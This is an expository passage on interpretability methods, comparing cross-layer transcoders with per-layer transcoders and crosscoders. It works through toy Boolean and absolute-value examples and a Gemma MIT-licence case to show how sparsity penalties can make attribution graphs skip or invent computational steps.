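Letting layers share a budget of latents, instead of giving each layer ten, raised the replacement score by 0.04. JumpReLU came second despite having the highest reconstruction error. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes. A higher replacement score can therefore come with a more crowded graph. All four dictionaries are CLTs, so the experiment doesn't test whether cross-layer decoders help.

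Scores from different models aren't directly comparable either. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are much smaller than Qwen3-8B. They also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. CLTs are still trained for low reconstruction error, in the hope that better graphs will follow.

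### What weakly causal crosscoders offer

Lindsey and colleagues described both weakly causal crosscoders on the residual stream and strictly causal crosscoders as promising for circuit analysis. Both designs had helped them simplify graphs of how latents interact, though they didn't yet know how best to check such graphs. Their note gives no graph scores for either design, and the later comparisons of CLTs with per-layer transcoders don't include a weakly causal crosscoder.

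A weakly causal crosscoder is attractive mainly because it represents what the residual stream contains at each layer, wherever it came from. In the earlier "bank" example, attention brings the river sense to the token "bank", and a residual-stream crosscoder has a latent for that sense there. A CLT graph has no such node, although it can show an edge from "river" to a later latent at "bank". Latents for the stream's contents can also help explain attention, because attention scores depend on what the stream contains at both tokens. Kamath and colleagues used a separate SAE for every layer for this purpose, whereas a weakly causal crosscoder could represent a persistent feature with a single latent.

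The weakly causal design's weakness is that it leaves the MLP's computation unexplained. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 have the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and an MLP adds feature 3 whenever features 1 and 2 are both present. A weakly causal latent for feature 3 reads the stream after the MLP, with encoder vector $(0,0,1)$. The latents for features 1 and 2 write $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ to the same layer. Both vectors have a zero dot product with the encoder vector, so the graph has no edges from features 1 and 2 to feature 3, even though the MLP computed feature 3 from them.

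A CLT latent could read the stream before the MLP with encoder vector $(1,1,0)$ and a threshold of 1.5. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, they contribute a total of 2, which activates the latent. The latent then writes feature 3 to the MLP's output, and the graph shows an edge from each of the two features. If only one of them is present, it contributes 1 and the latent stays inactive.

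To find the same connections with a residual-stream crosscoder, a researcher has to remove features 1 and 2 and run the real MLP, or calculate gradients through its neurons. Either method can show that the features matter on a given prompt, but neither gives a weight between latents that holds for other prompts.

### The pre/post-MLP crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues' pre/post-MLP crosscoder is the hybrid described earlier, which reads the stream before one MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. The lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors show which of three groups it belongs to:

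| Group | Writes mainly to | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-only | The incoming stream | A feature that the MLP doesn't pass on |
| Shared | Both | A feature that the MLP relays, often in a different direction |
| Post-only | The MLP's output | A feature that the MLP newly computes |

To find what feeds a post-only latent, one multiplies another latent's activation by the dot product of its pre-MLP decoder vector and the post-only latent's encoder vector. Suppose a latent for the word "special" has an activation of 2 and a pre-MLP decoder vector of $(1, 0)$. If a post-only latent for uniqueness has an encoder vector of $(0.8, 0.3)$, the connection has a weight of 1.6. Lindsey and colleagues calculate these weights for a single text or average them over many.

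Post-only latents write almost nothing to the incoming stream, so they barely influence the other latents in this calculation. The arrows therefore run from the incoming features to the newly computed ones, without loops. Two shared latents could still appear to drive each other, because both read and reconstruct the same incoming vector. An arrow between them would mean only that their directions overlap, not that one came first.

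A CLT has no decoder for the incoming stream, so it can't separate newly computed features from relayed ones by comparing decoder lengths. The pre/post-MLP crosscoder is therefore more informative for a close study of a single MLP.

This crosscoder can't show how the incoming features arose, however, because it doesn't cover earlier MLPs or attention. To trace a circuit through a whole model, a researcher would need one for every layer and would have to match latents between them. A feature that persists through ten layers could then have ten separate latents, which is the duplication that led Lindsey and colleagues to propose crosscoders.

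## Do causal designs show the steps the model actually takes?

The attribution graph of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may not show the steps the model actually takes, even though every arrow runs from an earlier point in the computation to a later one. A CLT latent that reads before MLP 1 can write to the output of MLP 10. If the model produces that output in several steps, the latent may predict it correctly in one step, and the graph omits the steps in between.

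Lindsey and colleagues raised the general concern in 2024, when they described going from neurons to SAE latents to crosscoders as a gradual move away from the literal model. With error terms added, the simplified model can match the original's activations at every layer, but it is still a different model. They still thought it plausible that the gain in interpretability would justify studying it.

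Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from their capital-city prompt. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

### One feature or two steps?

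CLTs are meant to merge the contributions of several layers, so a latent that writes to many MLPs isn't a fault in itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) distinguishes two cases. In cross-layer superposition, several MLPs add to the same feature almost in parallel, and one latent describes this well. In a multi-step circuit, one MLP computes an intermediate feature and a later MLP turns it into a new one, which requires at least two latents.

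The researchers suggest first comparing the directions the two MLPs write. If the earlier MLP's output is nearly perpendicular to the later MLP's, the earlier MLP isn't just building up the same feature. But two unrelated MLPs can also write perpendicular vectors, so this doesn't show that the later MLP uses the earlier one's output.

A better test is to remove the earlier MLP's contribution from the later MLP's input and leave everything else unchanged. If the two MLPs work in parallel, the later one should still make its own contribution. If the later one depends on the intermediate feature, its output will change. This test has a limitation too, because an MLP that only amplifies an earlier feature also depends on receiving it.

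### A circuit with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model well enough to check a CLT against them. The researchers therefore built a tiny model by hand, with two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and no attention. It takes four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Layer 0 has four neurons, two for each XOR:

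$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Suppose $a$ and $d$ are true, and $b$ and $c$ are false. Then $e$ and $h$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1. If $b$ is also true, $e$ falls to 0, and $h$ alone isn't enough to make $i$ positive. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

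The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly without ever activating a latent in layer 1. The CLT they analysed in detail used only eight latents, all in layer 0, with about two active per input.

These eight latents work as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four each detect a case where one XOR is false, and they cancel the corresponding outputs. A graph drawn from this CLT would show the inputs producing $i$ directly, with no arrow from $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

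In the real model, $i$ depends entirely on those four values. If we remove them from layer 1's input, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(-1)$, which is 0 for every input. The model then gets all four true cases wrong, whereas the CLT's graph implies that $i$ would survive.

Per-layer transcoders also achieved perfect reconstruction, but they kept the intermediate step. The layer-1 transcoder could have read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which were still in the stream, but its encoder had non-zero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

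In the toy model, the CLT predicts the intermediate values correctly but doesn't use them to predict the final one. Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that making a CLT reconstruct every layer's activations, not only the final output, would help keep its mechanisms close to the model's, but that requirement wasn't enough here.

#### Why an ordinary intervention can miss the error

Suppose a layer-0 latent writes $e$ and $h$ to the first MLP's output and $i$ to the second's, and a researcher tests the CLT's graph by switching that latent off. If they change only the first MLP's output, $e$ and $h$ disappear, so the real second MLP no longer produces $i$. If they hold both outputs at the CLT's new estimates, $i$ disappears by construction. Both results agree with the graph, even though its steps are wrong.

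To find the error, the researcher would have to remove $e$ and $h$ while leaving the original inputs unchanged. According to the CLT's graph, $i$ should not change, but it disappears. A successful intervention on a source latent is therefore good evidence that the latent matters, but weak evidence that its effect follows the path shown in the graph.

The published interventions on real models have a similar weakness. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related latents together, tried ending the intervention at different layers, and used the layer that gave the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse. Within the chosen range of layers, holding MLP outputs fixed also overwrites some of the indirect effects that would show whether an intermediate step matters.

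### Why training can favor a shortcut

Training rewards a CLT for accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Neither criterion favors the model's own steps over a shortcut that gives the same outputs.

We can see the incentive in a simplified version of the toy dictionary. Suppose one latent reads a particular true combination and writes $e$ and $h$, each with strength 1. The dictionary also has to produce $i$ with strength 1. The layer-0 latent can write $i$ itself, or a separate latent can read $e$ and $h$ before layer 1 and write $i$. With every active latent at value 1, the penalties are:

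| What the penalty measures | Same latent writes $i$ | Separate latent writes $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of decoder lengths | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Length of each latent's joined decoder vectors | 1.73 | 2.41 |
| Number of active latents | 1 | 2 |

Writing $e$ and $h$ together takes a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and writing $i$ takes another of length 1. If the penalty adds these lengths, the total is the same whichever latent writes $i$. If the penalty is the length of each latent's concatenated vectors, the shortcut has a penalty of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

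The advantage grows with the number of layers. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 in each of $n$ layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{n}$, while $n$ separate latents, one per layer, have a total length of $n$. For 16 layers, the joined length is 4 and the total for separate latents is 16. Extending a latent from 15 layers to 16 adds about 0.13 to its joined length.

Ameisen and colleagues' tanh penalty levels off, so it penalizes extra decoders even less when a latent is strongly active. If one decoder vector gives the tanh an input of 3, adding 15 more of the same length raises the penalty by only 0.005, whereas activating a second latent with one such vector raises it by 0.995.

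CLTs that cap the number of active latents do not penalize decoder length. However, if each layer has its own cap, later layers still have their own latents to use, so moving everything into early layers helps less than it would under one shared cap.

A shortcut may still need many more latents. If the toy model combined 10 XORs instead of two, it would need only 21 neurons, two for each XOR and one to combine them. A lookup table with one latent for each true combination would need $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings, which would push a CLT back toward the model's intermediate features. But real text contains only a small fraction of all possible token combinations, so a CLT may do well in training without a complete table.

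The same concern applies in principle to weakly causal crosscoders, because their latents can also write a later result without reading the steps that produced it. The experiments here cover only CLTs.

### Early layers in real models

If CLTs replace deep computations with shallow ones, they should use more latents in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. To test this on GPT-2 small, the researchers trained both designs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active in each.

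In the CLT, the number of active latents in layer 0 was often more than three times the number in later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers. The per-layer transcoders shared one loss summed over all layers, so they could also have used more latents in some layers than in others. The difference therefore seems to come from the cross-layer decoders and not from the activations alone.

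One would expect active latents to be concentrated in the early layers if the CLT takes shortcuts, but also if it works as intended. When later MLPs only amplify an early feature, they compute no new feature for the CLT to skip, so it needs no further latents for them.

A second experiment used existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a CLT and the per-layer transcoders from Google's first Gemma Scope release. The researchers say they ran 60 prompts, split equally between memorised text, prompts they wrote and random sentences from the internet, but the caption of their plot gives 45. For each attribution graph, they calculated the share of the total positive edge weight that came from latents in the first layer, the first two layers, and so on.

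For per-layer transcoders, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. For the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. Part of this difference may come from how the graphs assign effects to layers. An edge from a CLT latent combines the effects of all the latent's decoders and counts them at the layer the latent reads. If a latent reads layer 0 and has its main effect through MLP 20, that effect is counted at layer 0. A per-layer transcoder needs a latent in layer 20 to write the same vector, so the effect is counted at layer 20 instead.

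The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different projects, so their training may account for some of the difference. The GPT-2 experiment is better controlled, but it measures where latents are active, not whether they omit steps. The researchers call this evidence indirect.

### The MIT licence

The most detailed example from a real model concerns the MIT licence, a short text included in many software projects. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The question is whether the model only recalls the memorised text or also uses general rules of grammar.

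Using per-layer transcoders, the researchers found two groups of late-layer latents that promote "sell". One promotes words related to selling, such as "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form. The graph also has direct connections from words in the licence to the first group, which may be a memorisation mechanism. The researchers concluded that the general grammar circuit remains active and that memorisation adds a correction to it.

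They then tested whether the verb latents were specific to the licence. A language model wrote 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents activated at the expected positions in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Steering against the latents with a strength of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a licence the researchers made up, the same intervention shifted the predictions toward words such as "publishing" and "printing".

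The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes words about selling, and another that responds to the commas in the list of verbs. But these connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which identify individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the latents for present-tense verbs. If the graph is taken literally, the model recalls the licence from its tokens and makes little use of grammar.

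The interventions show that the per-layer latents systematically affect verb forms in the original model, even in text other than the licence, so they are harder to dismiss as inventions of the transcoders. But the model may not need them to predict "sell" here, since pushing activations along a direction can change an output that normally has another cause. The researchers also concede that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the per-layer transcoders could be adding intermediate structure the model doesn't have.

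We can't tell which account is right by checking agreement with the model's outputs, because both designs can match them about equally well, as they did in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*. In the licence example, a better test would be to remove the verb information after the MLP that produces it and compare the model's response with each graph's prediction.

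### Does a skipped step matter?

When the researchers posted their results online, one commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The commenter suggested testing whether the CLT still matched the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1.

The simplified lookup table could agree with the model on all 16 training inputs and still compute a different function. Suppose the latent for the combination $(1,-1,1,-1)$ multiplies each input by its sign in that combination, adds the results to get 4, and writes a quarter of its activation to $i$. This gives the correct value, 1. If every input doubles in size, the latent's activation doubles too, so it predicts 2. In the model, however, $e$ and $g$ both rise to 3, and $i$ becomes 5.

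Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than generalisation. One model might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both could give the right answer to every problem, but an explanation of one would be wrong about the other.

The appropriate standard depends on the purpose of the explanation. Two methods that give the same output for every input are interchangeable if a researcher only wants to predict what a model will do, but not if the researcher wants to know whether the model performs an intermediate calculation, or to intervene on that calculation.

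Another commenter pointed out that a single MLP could compute the toy function, and wondered whether it mattered that the CLT did so too. Lange replied that the original model takes two steps, and that a CLT should explain how that model solves the task, not just reconstruct its activations.

The same commenter also found the licence example unconvincing, since it might show only that this CLT missed one middle-layer feature. Lange answered that this was the problem, because the sparsity loss encourages CLTs to miss such features. He said the team was working on more cases.

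The toy model and the penalty calculation support Lange's claim that the incentive exists, but they don't establish how often it determines what a large CLT learns. A single missing latent could also result from limited dictionary size or poor training. Training several CLTs on the same model, varying only the dictionary size or the penalty for extra decoders, and looking for the verb latents in each could separate these causes.

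Lange also mentioned that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which the team had expected to be the simplest cases, and that they couldn't explain why. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that CLTs are simply good at replacing computations with lookup tables, since one might then expect memorised text to suit them.

### Single-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

Disagreement with a per-layer transcoder doesn't by itself show that a CLT is wrong, because the per-layer transcoder may be the one that is wrong. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a transcoder that learns the wrong mechanism without skipping any layers. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

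The model in this example takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons for each position do this exactly:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

Most training inputs are random lists in which each entry is either zero or a number between −1 and 1. A transcoder learns almost exactly the expected latents on these inputs, one for positive values and one for negative values at each position.

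Olah then made one list, $p$, more common. It has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that detects the whole list and outputs it. The latents for the three individual positions stopped responding to $p$.

The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the proper solution needs three active latents on $p$, while memorising the list needs only one. In Olah's tests, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often the list was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. The original model does not treat $p$ specially, so only the transcoder memorises.

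Suppose the memorising latent computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and writes its value to all three positions. For $(1,1,1)$, it correctly gives 1 everywhere. For $(0.9,1,1)$, the model returns $(0.9,1,1)$, but the latent wrongly gives $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$ because changing the first input changes all three of its outputs.

Olah regards it as a risk that a dictionary used to model computation will describe steps the model doesn't take. An SAE describes what activations contain, and any understandable set of latents that explains them can give a faithful description. A transcoder also implies something about how the model produces its output, and this can be wrong even when its latents are easy to interpret and reconstruct the training data well.

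He also gives a reason to expect limited damage. Each single-layer transcoder has to predict the real output of one MLP from its real input with a single nonlinearity, so it can't depart very far from the model's steps. A CLT can depart further because it can predict a late MLP's output from much earlier activations, as in the Boolean example.

Even so, the two kinds of transcoder did about equally well in Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests on a real model. By the same measure, CLTs became slightly less faithful as their dictionaries grew, even though their reconstruction improved.

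#### Matching how the output responds

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the memorised list, the first three rows and columns of the correct Jacobian and the memorising latent's Jacobian are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

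Both give the right output at $p$, but the second has six wrong entries in its Jacobian. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for such differences to the training loss. Calculating every entry would take far too much computation for a large model, so Olah compares how the two respond to random changes in the input, which gives the right answer on average.

In the absolute-value model, this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three affected positions remained slightly distorted. But a transcoder could reduce the penalty by using barely active latents with large weights, which alter the Jacobian without explaining much of the output. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable when the model uses superposition. If ten neurons share one feature and also help represent others, the true Jacobian includes traces of those other features, which an interpretable dictionary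 should probably leave out.

Olah tested the method only on a single-layer transcoder. The same comparison would reveal the shortcut in the Boolean CLT, because the real output $i$ responds to $e$ and $h$, while a CLT with no active layer-1 latents does not.

### Changing what a CLT is allowed to learn

The paper that introduced the Boolean model proposes several changes to CLTs but doesn't test them systematically. It describes penalizing the sum of decoder lengths, instead of the joined length, as the most promising near-term experiment. As the earlier table shows, this removes the reward for letting one latent write to both layers. It would still leave a tie in that example, so it wouldn't favor the model's own steps.

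Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, replied that he had experimented a little with such a penalty. It made little difference to how the number of active latents varied between layers, and it produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Hansen suggested that adding another loss term to penalise decoder lengths directly might help.

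The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. If the sum of lengths goes inside it, a clearly active latent has a penalty close to 1, however many layers it writes to. For each additional decoder to add substantially to the penalty, the loss would have to apply tanh to each layer separately and then add the results. With an input of 3 per layer, a latent writing to 16 layers would then have a penalty of about 15.9 instead of 1. Hansen's result is therefore evidence against only one version of the proposed remedy, and other ways of penalizing layers separately could still work.

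Other proposals have their own drawbacks:

| Change | How it could help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise uneven numbers of active latents | Discourages moving computation into early layers | May create latents in layers that really do little |
| Let latents write only to the next few MLPs | Prevents long jumps | Still allows shortcuts within the window |
| Reward latents that track real neurons | Ties latents to the model's internal states | Neurons often respond to several unrelated features |

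The second change would also make training take much less compute. A CLT for an 80-layer model has 3,240 decoder matrices if every latent can write to all later MLPs, but only about 400 if each can write to five. The researchers expect this limit to prevent many of the worst cases, in which a latent skips a long series of steps. It wouldn't have helped in the Boolean model, where the shortcut spans only two layers. It would also split features that persist or build up over more than five layers, bringing back some of the duplicates that CLTs are meant to remove.

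#### Sparse connections

Another response is to train the connections between latents as well as the latents themselves. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCALAR* that training SAEs separately does not encourage sparse connections across layers, so one latent may affect many later ones and make circuits larger than necessary.

One early-stage project built sparse connections into CLTs on Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. It combined the CLTs with SAEs on attention outputs and gave every possible connection between latents an on-off switch. In simplified form, the value of latent $t$ before its activation rule is

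$$\sum_s M_{ts}\,\big(W_{\text{enc},t}\cdot W_{\text{dec},s}\big)\,z_s$$

where $M_{ts}$ is 1 if latent $s$ connects to latent $t$ and 0 otherwise. Training chooses the switches, which then stay the same for every prompt. A researcher can therefore see which connections exist without deciding afterwards which small weights to ignore.

During training, the dictionaries run in two ways. In the ordinary run, they read the original model's activations. In the sparse run, they read only the earlier latents they are connected to and a direct contribution from the residual stream at the start of the model. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction in both runs, penalises connections, and includes a term meant to keep the sparse connections faithful to the original circuits. Without the ordinary run, the dictionaries could become a separate model that computes the same activations in a different way.

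Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections increased. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per latent, many latents and connections seemed interpretable. But many other latents never became active, and errors accumulated between layers even with all the switches on. The researcher doubted that the result gave much more insight than looking at the largest weights between ordinary dictionaries, and expected clear gains only below about 20 connections.

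Scaling the method would also be difficult. Two 10,000-latent dictionaries have 100 million possible connections between them, and the full method needs switches for every pair of dictionaries. Like ordinary CLT graphs, the method does not explain attention patterns.

Sparse connections could remove accidental links between latents, but they don't by themselves prevent a CLT from skipping a step. The lookup table for the Boolean model already has very few connections, because its latents read the inputs directly and write the final answer.
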